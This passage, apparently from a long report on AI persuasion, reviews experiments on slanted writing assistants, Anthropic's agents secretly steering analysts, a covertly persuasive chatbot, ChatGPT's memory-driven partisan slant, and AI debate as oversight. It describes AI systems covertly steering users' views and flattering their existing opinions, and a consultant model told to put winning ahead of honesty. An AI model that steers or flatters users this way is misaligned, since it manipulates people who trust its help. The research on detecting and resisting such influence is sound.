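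People can also be wrong about their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Someone persuaded by an appeal to shame or fear may likewise credit the statistic that came with it, especially since evidence is a more respectable reason for changing one's mind.

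People's feelings don't always change along with their opinions. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, participants moved towards their opponents' position without thinking any better of them. Respect rose only after the two kinds of conversation about teachers, in which the AI often argued for tolerance. By contrast, Lisa Argyle told Science News that the election chatbots mainly changed how warmly people felt about the candidate they opposed. Ratings of support for a candidate partly reflect feeling, so factual arguments can change feelings, and a single rating can't separate feeling from opinion.

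An experiment could better separate the effects of facts and feeling by keeping the facts the same and changing the wording. One group would read that patrols cut killings by a given number, and another would read the same figure with words such as "shameful" and "innocent", which express both emotion and moral judgment. William Brady and colleagues found in 2017 that each such word in a political tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, but people can share a message without being persuaded by it. Researchers would need to measure belief in the figure and support for the patrols separately. If both groups believed the figure equally but the second supported patrols more, the difference would come from feeling or from a value judgment implied by the wording.

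## Slanted assistants in everyday use

In the experiments described so far, people could usually tell that someone was arguing for a position, even if they did not know who. Much of the AI text people read at work or at home does not openly argue for anything. It finishes a sentence, summarises an event or suggests a method, and a slant in it may influence people without being recognised and judged as an argument. Experiments on writing assistants have found clear influence of this kind. But when a chatbot slipped arguments into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks, their views barely changed.

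### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Autocomplete tools suggest the next few words while someone writes, and the writer accepts, edits or ignores them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people online to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. The assistant affected both what participants wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

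The survey result matters more than the posts because participants answered the survey without the assistant's suggestions. A paid participant may accept suggestions just to finish her post sooner, which would put the assistant's opinions in it without changing her own.

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on that study, then tested political questions with a larger team. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people from online participant pools. Science Advances published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

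The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants also wrote about genetically modified organisms and fracking, the extraction of gas by breaking up shale. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the researchers gave the assistant left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing positions on fracking and prisoners' voting rights. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position whether that position was left-wing or right-wing.

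For comparison, the researchers showed some participants similar suggestions as static text. The assistant changed opinions more than the static text did, so the arguments in the suggestions cannot account for all of its influence. Receiving the suggestions while writing increased their effect, perhaps only because participants paid more attention to them. Autocomplete suggestions appear where the writer is looking, so she may read them more closely than static text elsewhere on the screen.

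Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most participants did not realise the suggestions were biased. According to Scientific American, participants also tended not to notice that their views had changed. The researchers told some people before the task that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but neither message reduced the shift in their opinions.

### What happens to the writer's own ideas

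*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes a reason the influence is hard to notice. People who write alone search their memories for things to say, but those who write with an AI tend to evaluate and build on its suggestions instead.

In the police patrol example, a woman writing alone might start from the evening when officers searched her brother on his way home. If an assistant suggests "Patrols keep families safe", she only has to decide whether she can accept the sentence, and she probably can, since it is roughly true. She checks each later suggestion the same way and never mentions her brother. She may judge each sentence well, but the assistant has changed which considerations she judges.

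Naaman said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". To the writer it feels like expressing her own thoughts with some help. She also ends up with a text under her own name that defends the position, and arguing for a position is known to draw people towards it. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King reported that students who delivered a talk for an assigned position generally moved further towards it than students who listened. Little and Nunnari's participants, who had to argue about ballot propositions, also moved towards the positions they argued for.

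This may also explain why the warnings failed. To correct for a biased assistant, a writer needs to know which of her opinions it affected, in what direction and by how much, and a warning to be careful doesn't give her that information. If the warning comes after the task, she already has her own reasons for what she wrote. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues told students that they were good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores were invented. The students still believed, to some extent, that they were as good or bad at it as they had been told.

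Warnings have worked better in conversations, where people can see an argument and answer it, but the results are mixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of partisan bias weakened ChatGPT's effect, but their general notice did not. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning does help people who then have at least three exchanges with a model that is trying to change their views. But in *Just the Facts*, the data were about 6.5 times more probable if announcing the AI's intention to persuade made no difference than if it did. These conversations differed in topic and in the wording of the warnings, so no single explanation fits all the results.

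### Professional analysts and a coin toss

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether experts notice when an assistant steers them. Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* (roughly, "AI is quietly manipulating our decisions") describes the experiment. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming and data work, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme. They had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare results, how broad to make the evaluation and how to weight the data. Each choice had two defensible options that affected how successful the programme would look.

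A coin toss decided which option each agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agents were instructed to argue for that option persuasively without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence pointed to the other one. The analysts chose the option assigned to their agent 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had made no difference.

Among analysts who had a preference before they consulted the agent, 60% switched when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. In their written justifications, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes word for word, but only 15% acknowledged the borrowing. 52% regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

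Both options were reasonable, so following the coin flip was not a factual mistake. But many analysts believed they had reached their own judgment, when a different flip would probably have reversed it. This is a failure of stability under reflection, which requires a person to know what her verdict depends on. Choosing between defensible methods is also like answering a contested value question in that the data alone do not settle it.

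The agents had less influence on the last decision, whether to extend the programme to all members. Of the analysts whose agent recommended extending it, 54% chose to do so, compared with 36% of those whose agent advised against it. By then, the analysts had results to compare with a fixed threshold, a productivity gain of 3 to 4%. This clear standard seems to have limited the agents' influence, although their earlier suggestions may have shaped the results. Anthropic had made the agents' preferences unusually strong to measure their influence, so an ordinary assistant would probably sway people less.

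### Summaries of historical events

People who read a summary usually just want to find out what happened, not to write something or make a decision. Shu, Karell and colleagues at Yale studied this situation in PNAS Nexus in 2026. They had 1,912 people read about two historical events and compared how GPT-4o's summaries and Wikipedia's account affected readers' opinions. The differences were small.

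A summary can be slanted even when every sentence in it is true, and checking its facts would not reveal the slant. An account of a city's policing could accurately report both the fall in killings after patrols began and the number of innocent people officers searched, but the order and the space given to each would still suggest a verdict.

Wikipedia is a sensible comparison because many people would otherwise read it, but the experiment then measures only the difference in effect between a GPT-4o summary and a Wikipedia article. If both lean the same way, the effect of their shared slant does not appear in the result. The small effects are therefore evidence against the idea that a GPT-4o summary changes opinions much more than an encyclopedia article does, but they do not show that either text is neutral.

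### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued by stealth

All of these people used the AI for a task the researchers had set. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) let people choose what to talk about. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that, without revealing its purpose, argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

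Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted attitudes in the same population by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21-point effect is in line with the survey experiments of Chen and colleagues, which Kalla also worked on and in which chatbots mostly moved opinion by 10 to 20 points. So Kalla's participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

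The stealth effect is small even with a generous allowance for chance. If the groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,053 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(1/1,053 + 1/1,053) ≈ 0.085 standard deviations

Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow this range. Its upper end is about 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

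Kalla's abstract does not give the number of times the policy came up, and a great deal depends on it. The average effect on the stealth group is:

average effect = share of users who discussed the policy × average effect on those users

The average alone is compatible with very different combinations.

| Share of users who discussed the policy | Implied effect on those users (standard deviations) |
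|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.136 |
| 9% | about 0.37, as much as the open conversation |

If nearly everyone discussed the policy, hidden argument is weak and poses little danger. If only one user in eleven did, hidden argument could be as persuasive as open argument, and the other users were unaffected because they asked about other things. That would be less reassuring, because a chatbot's owner could choose a subject that people raise more often or have the chatbot bring it up.

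Timing may also have favoured the open conversation, which came at the end. A hidden argument from the third week had five weeks to fade, and in earlier experiments between half and two-thirds of the effect had disappeared after a month.

Kalla concludes more broadly that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This reasoning holds for users who are busy with something else, but it is weaker for people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for, since they start the conversation about politics themselves.

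### Why one kind of hidden influence works and another does not

In the writing experiments, every participant wrote about an issue on which the assistant was slanted, saw its suggestions throughout, and answered questions about that issue soon afterwards. Kalla's participants saw an argument only when something in their own lives happened to bring up one economic policy. If the Cornell team gave people a slanted assistant for eight weeks of ordinary emails, its average effect on their view of the death penalty might be close to zero, because hardly anyone would write about it.

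Users' attention also differs between open political conversations and everyday tasks. In a political conversation, the user is focused on the issue, and the AI can make many claims and answer objections. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with her household budget and gets a sentence about tax policy is thinking about the budget. She may not resist the sentence, but she may hardly read it. In the historical summaries, people did read the slanted text, but it described past events, so they had to make any connection to their present views themselves.

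A writing assistant also involves its user more than Kalla's stealth chatbot did. Users could skim and forget the chatbot's answers, but a writer has to decide what to do with each suggestion and then present the result as their own. This involvement may matter as much as the amount of exposure, although no experiment has yet varied the two separately. One could do so by having some people write with a slanted assistant and others read the finished texts, and by varying within each group whether an issue comes up once or many times.

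On this account, the risk is concentrated in particular tasks. Over a year, a biased assistant would change the average office worker's opinion of police patrols very little. It could have much more influence on a council employee who spends a week using it to draft a report on whether to fund them, and her report then reaches people who never used the assistant.

### Slant in people's own accounts

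Researchers introduced the slants in these experiments. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published by a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes a test of whether commercial ChatGPT is slanted in everyday use. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 American users in five states asked election questions in their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), without being told whether memory was on.

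Two answers to the same question differ somewhat even without memory, so the researchers used that difference as their baseline. With memory on, answers differed by a further 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone hardly changed. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

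These results are preliminary, and the slant is tiny. A user almost certainly wouldn't notice it, because she never sees the answers other users would get. It also pushes her towards opinions she already holds, which makes it a mild form of sycophancy and the opposite of what Kalla's stealth chatbot did. An experiment designed to detect people changing sides would miss it.

In October 2026, Yale researchers had about 2,500 people ask chatbots about their Senate elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). All the participants used chatbots at least weekly, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. ChatGPT was far more likely to recommend a candidate once users had described their views, doing so in 79% of those conversations, compared with 40% for Claude. The researchers did not assess whether the recommendations were accurate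 or biased.

A chatbot that matches a voter's stated priorities to a candidate can be useful, like a well-informed friend. But the chatbot selects which priorities to ask about and how to weigh them, much as Anthropic's agents selected which method to favour. The voter may see the result as her own view applied to the facts.

Some chatbot answers could affect an election without changing anyone's opinion. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that a test of seven major chatbots and AI search tools for a non-profit group found that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The group judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers partly used a programming interface, but the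 testers got comparable results from the website. A voter would have to check the official site to detect such errors, because skill at judging arguments would not reveal them.

### The argument about the 2026 midterms

By autumn 2026, laboratory studies had found that AI could out-argue champion debaters and raise more money than professional canvassers. Campaigns had the same technology, so observers could look for its effects in the midterms.

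Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI-generated political messages did not win people over. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it for Republicans, who lost badly. He reasons that if the advertisements had persuaded people late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. He thinks experiments show persuasion under the easiest conditions, because participants have agreed to pay attention and probably do not hold their opinions strongly.

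The advertisements are poor evidence about AI arguments because they contained hardly any arguments. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one that showed a Michigan Democrat and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse labelled "definitely not communism". A Democratic strategist thought such absurdity was one reason the ads failed. An election result also cannot show how Republicans would have done without the ads, and a four-point polling error can hide a small effect in either direction.

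Chatbot canvassing resembles the experiments more closely. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, vendors say that a campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and an AI agent texts voters, discusses that material with anyone who replies and records what they care about. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trained its agent in deep canvassing, a method that made models less persuasive in the British experiments. Most states do not require disclosure that the agent is an AI.

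Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, was impressed by how many people engaged. His firm had sent over 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 12 for every 1,000 messages. Tadepalli considers a similar figure a failure. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10 and 20% of those stayed in contact for an hour or more, or two or three of every 1,000 targeted voters.

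A rough calculation shows why both men can be right about the facts. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one participant in 25 changed how they said they would vote. If Vector's 35,000 conversations had worked equally well, they would have switched 1,400 voters across all the firm's campaigns. That would be a remarkable success rate per conversation, but too small a number to see in the national result. The estimate is probably too high, because voters who answer a campaign's texts may already support it, and some conversations may have been very short.

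Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion in practice. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing their existing view is harder still. Even so, he cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If that estimate is right, chatbots are still a modest improvement on ordinary campaigning despite low response rates. However, the estimate rests on survey experiments. In one of these, described in PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, 5,150 people recruited online watched a teacher's three-minute video in favour of immigration, talked with a chatbot that posed as a human, or served as a comparison group.

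Some evidence supports people who remain worried, though little of it concerns votes. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* quotes political scientists who say that some covert operations may not have come to light yet. Strategists expect AI advertisements to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones by 2028. More people also now bring political questions to chatbots unprompted, so the chatbots don't have to win their attention first. Surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Undetected influence is possible, but the lack of detection is not evidence that it happened.

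Campaigns could measure the effect of chatbot canvassing by letting the chatbot text everyone and randomising voters only after they reply, so that some discuss the candidate and others discuss, say, where to vote. If one conversation in 25 switches a vote, a trial with about 2,500 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Randomly leaving half of the voters off the chatbot's list and later asking everyone how they would vote would cost far more and be impractical. With 12 conversations per 1,000 voters, the two halves would differ by about 0.05 percentage points, and researchers would need answers from roughly 18 million people in each half to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

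## AI debates judged by people with strong prior beliefs

People who talk with a persuasive AI rarely notice its false claims, and warnings have had mixed results. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner, so each system has a reason to point out the other's false claims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people in charge of them. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debater with the true answer should usually win, even when the judge could not have found that answer alone.

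Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question the AI but hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, although an ordinary chatbot is usually right more than half the time.

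### The reading-comprehension experiment

Early support for debate came from experiments with human debaters. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

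Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. They expected debate's advantage over consultancy to grow with skill, because better debaters should miss less and better consultants should obscure more.

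The judges in these debates had no opinions to defend. In 91% of the debates, the judge began almost exactly undecided, giving each answer a 45 to 55% chance. The judges could also rely on the quotations. People who judge political arguments seldom begin undecided or have quotations they can rely on.

### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones.

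Before the debates, judges with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%, so these general beliefs did little to predict whether a judge would be right about the particular claims being debated. For example, someone who believes in masks can still be wrong about a specific claim about them.

Each judge first called the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as the consultant or as both debaters, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. The models could cite both reliable and misleading web sources, and the consultant was instructed to put winning ahead of complete honesty. Judges had to rely on the arguments alone. After the last round, they answered again and explained their decision. A session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers analysed 448 consultancy sessions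 and 448 debates.

### Two sessions from the judge's seat

In one consultancy, a sceptical judge began 75% confident in a true claim, that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the COVID virus. The consultant argued that the claim was false. It mentioned a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou where air conditioning may have helped droplets spread, but attributed this to the direction of the airflow, not the air conditioning. When the judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that could contain the virus, the consultant conceded that they do, but repeated that the real danger was poor ventilation. The judge ended up 100% confident that the claim was false, reasoning that COVID would otherwise have spread more.

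The judge asked the right question, but only the consultant was there to answer it. An opponent could have pointed out that the air conditioner produced the airflow, so the restaurant study supported the claim.

Debate can also lead a judge away from the correct answer. Another sceptical judge assessed the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. The judge began with 53% confidence that the claim was false, which matched the answer key. Debater A, arguing that it was true, cited British figures showing that 43% of male donors had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a trial, compared with 29% of female donors. Debater B replied that men's antibodies decline faster, but admitted that men may produce more at first. B did not answer when the judge asked about the limitations of its studies. The judge switched to "true", with 78% confidence, because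 B had changed the subject and conceded the point.

This counts as an error, but the judge followed the arguments well. The debater with the correct answer defended it badly, which was also a common cause of errors in the reading-comprehension debates. By the end, the debaters were arguing about whether "often have higher levels" refers to an initial peak or a lasting difference, and more evidence about antibodies could not have settled that question.

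### The effect on accuracy

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics.

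The 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant. A gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the two procedures were equally good for sceptics. Sceptics had also been 2.7 points more accurate at the start of the debates than at the start of the consultancies. Their accuracy rose by 7.0 points in debates and 5.0 in consultancies, a difference of 2.0 points. The experiment therefore does not establish that debate works better than consultancy for people who distrust mainstream science.

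The results are most revealing when the consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer.

| First answer and consultant's position | Mainstream judges who switched | Sceptical judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right, consultant wrong | 60.5% of 76 sessions | 39.1% of 64 sessions |
| Judge wrong, consultant right | 77.5% of 40 sessions | 72.1% of 43 sessions |

When a consultant argued for the wrong answer against mainstream judges who had been right, only 39.5% of them stayed right and 60.5% switched. When the consultant was right and the judges had been wrong, 77.5% switched. The likelihood ratio was therefore only about 1.3 (77.5 ÷ 60.5), so a mainstream judge's switch was very weak evidence that the consultant was right. For sceptics the ratio was 1.8.

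Judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, so they were more often too easily persuaded than too stubborn. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless write that disagreement often made judges resist. Mainstream judges may have been more impressed by citations of health agencies and medical journals, but the researchers did not test this.

Debate mainly helped mainstream judges keep answers that were already right. They abandoned 13% of their correct answers in debates and 36% in consultancies, even though every debate included a case for the wrong answer and only about half of the consultancies did. They corrected their wrong answers about equally often, 43% of the time in debates and 42% in consultancies.

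### Confidence and the Brier score

The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, which compares a judge's confidence with the outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

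The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. After a consultancy, judges would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

The Brier score also reflects accuracy, so calibration may not explain all of this difference. Judges who were always 80% sure would score 0.219 if they were right 70.1% of the time, as judges were after debates, and 0.280 if they were right 60.0% of the time, as judges were after consultancies. Accuracy alone could therefore explain about 0.06 of the 0.104 difference. Misplaced confidence probably explains much of the rest. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points in consultancies and 9.9 in debates. Even after debates, judges who were more than 80% confident tended to be overconfident.

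The confidence scale adds some noise. One judge called a claim true with a confidence of 20, presumably meaning "I'm not sure", but under the Brier score this is scored as an 80% chance that the claim is false. Both procedures used the same scale, so the noise affects the comparison between them less than the comparison with 0.25.

### Few judges, many sessions

The 448 sessions of each kind came from at most 68 people, who completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each. One gullible judge could therefore contribute several errors. A standard formula shows how much information such repetition costs:

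effective sessions = sessions ÷ (1 + (sessions per judge − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between results from the same judge were 0.1 (an invented but plausible figure), the 448 consultancies would provide as much information as 287 sessions each with a different judge, and the 448 debates as much as 252. The 76 sessions in which a wrong consultant opposed mainstream judges who were right involved no more than 34 judges. When Rahman and colleagues used a regression that accounted for repeated sessions with the same judge, they could not confirm that debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics.

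A more serious problem is that the researchers did not randomly assign judges to the two procedures. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They were only slightly more accurate at the start, but careful people may also learn more from any exchange of arguments, so some of debate's 10-point advantage may be due to differences in the judges.

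### One debate per judge

A newer experiment avoids the problem of repeated sessions by having each person take part only once. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 native English speakers on Prolific as judges. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4o, argued about little-known facts from ten areas of science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

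Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultancy. Only the rise was statistically significant. But the debate group started well below 50%, so random guessing on the second answer would have raised its accuracy by 8.7 points on average. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Judging by the percentages, there were 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the margin of error on that difference would be about 15 points either way. The result agrees with the COVID-19 experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

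Carro and colleagues also found that judges' confidence helped identify the more reliable verdicts. Among all the judges who had read a debate, alone or in a group, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident, though even these judges were overconfident. The accuracy of a vote that combined several people's answers, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate.

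Both experiments compare debate with a consultant that is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied the more ordinary situation of a model that is usually right. They gave 192 Prolific participants difficult questions and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly, and told participants that the model was mostly but not always right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking with it. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

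The reason may be that doubt also has a cost. When a model is right three times out of four, a gain of 12 points on the questions it gets wrong disappears if people lose 4 points on the questions it gets right:

0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 4 = 0

In a second study, participants could check the model's answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. If a model is usually reliable, a debate about its answer would have to do better than trusting the model, which is a harder test than beating consultancy.

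### Questions without an answer key

Accuracy and Brier scores require a correct answer. The question of police patrols has no agreed answer, but parts of a debate about it could still help a judge.

Debaters have a reason to challenge each other's arguments, most clearly when one relies on a false factual premise, such as an invented crime statistic. Researchers could plant false statistics and measure how often judges reject them. Debaters also have a reason to mention harms that their opponent's argument leaves out.

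A debater can also test a value premise by applying it to another case. If one side argues that a city's first duty is to whoever is in the greatest danger, the other could ask whether the council should then spend the money on a road that kills more people than violent crime does. If the judge would reject that conclusion, she has learned that she cares about other things besides danger.

Debaters also reply to each other, unlike the two halves of a balanced answer, but it is unclear how much the replies add. According to Recchia and colleagues, the strongest alternative to debate in earlier research by Arnesen and colleagues was "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer. Much of debate's benefit may come from hearing both sides. An experiment on political questions could test this by giving some people a debate and others only the same opening arguments.

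The two debaters can agree on every fact about the patrols and still honestly disagree about whether the lives saved justify searching innocent people. In that case, the idea that lies are harder to defend than to expose gives no reason to expect the better side to win.

No particular verdict can be the standard for better judgment on this part of the question, but a judge could be considered better if her verdict does not depend on irrelevant things, such as who spoke last or which model argued which side. She could also be expected to state the losing side's case in terms its supporters accept and to say which premise decided the matter for her. Researchers could measure all of this, for instance by showing the same debate in two different orders or asking supporters of the losing side to rate the judge's summary. No single measure would be enough, because a judge who ignores both debaters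 and votes as she always has would also be unaffected by who spoke last.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 145 questions without a factual answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers first asked each model for its own view several times and in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results are at most a hint about how people would respond.

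When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage. Researchers could catch some of the resulting errors on factual questions by checking verdicts against an answer key, but on moral questions they could detect the effect only by switching the speaking order and seeing whether the verdict changed.

Models that could choose a side also tended to pick the one that suited a description of the judge, even though the researchers had written the description to conflict with the model's own view. Assigning the debaters opposite sides prevents them from both arguing for what a human judge already believes.

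The models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for their own view, but another AI judge rated their arguments against it as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Here too, the arguments rated as better persuaded less often. Carro and colleagues take the persuasive advantage as support for the idea that lying is harder, since a model that argues against its own view is in a sense lying. But the first judge may have shared the debaters' views, as models trained on similar text often do.

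If models also persuade people better when they argue for their own view, this would help judges on factual questions where the models' views are mostly true. On the question of police patrols, it would favour whichever policy the models prefer. Having the debaters swap sides would not remove the advantage if both preferred the same policy, and a judge who saw only the debate could not detect it.

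## Checking a single AI argument, step by step

Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets one argument and has to find the objections herself, whereas in an AI debate a second system supplies them. The seven steps below are one way to find them. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, often on texts written by people, but not the whole sequence.

### Whether experience is enough

People would have less need for a checking procedure if they learned from use which chatbots to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on this. In the first three, psychology undergraduates in the United States answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, all with a right answer, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser (GPT-4.5 in the first two experiments). In the first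 four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students were told the right answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Learned the right answers? | Followed an assistant that had been right four times | Followed an assistant that had been wrong four times |
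|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the right answers followed a consistently wrong assistant about as often as a consistently right one. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. The bottom two rows matter most because those students started out right and about 95% confident, and the assistant was always wrong. It persuaded nearly half of those who got no feedback to abandon a correct answer, even though it had already misled them four times.

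In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the reliable one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed it just as much. They also somewhat resisted individual falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, also without feedback, the assistant persuaded students 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they did not carry that resistance over to the next question, even though the instructions had told them that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

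Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. An assistant with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of a correct answer, compared with 38% when they could not check its record.

People don't get feedback on whether they were right about assisted dying, so experience alone is unlikely to show them whether a chatbot's political arguments are good. Being corrected by a chatbot may not teach them much either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that such conversations changed people's beliefs but did not make them better at judging the next claim alone.

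### An argument for assisted dying

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether her country should allow assisted dying, and gets this (invented) answer:

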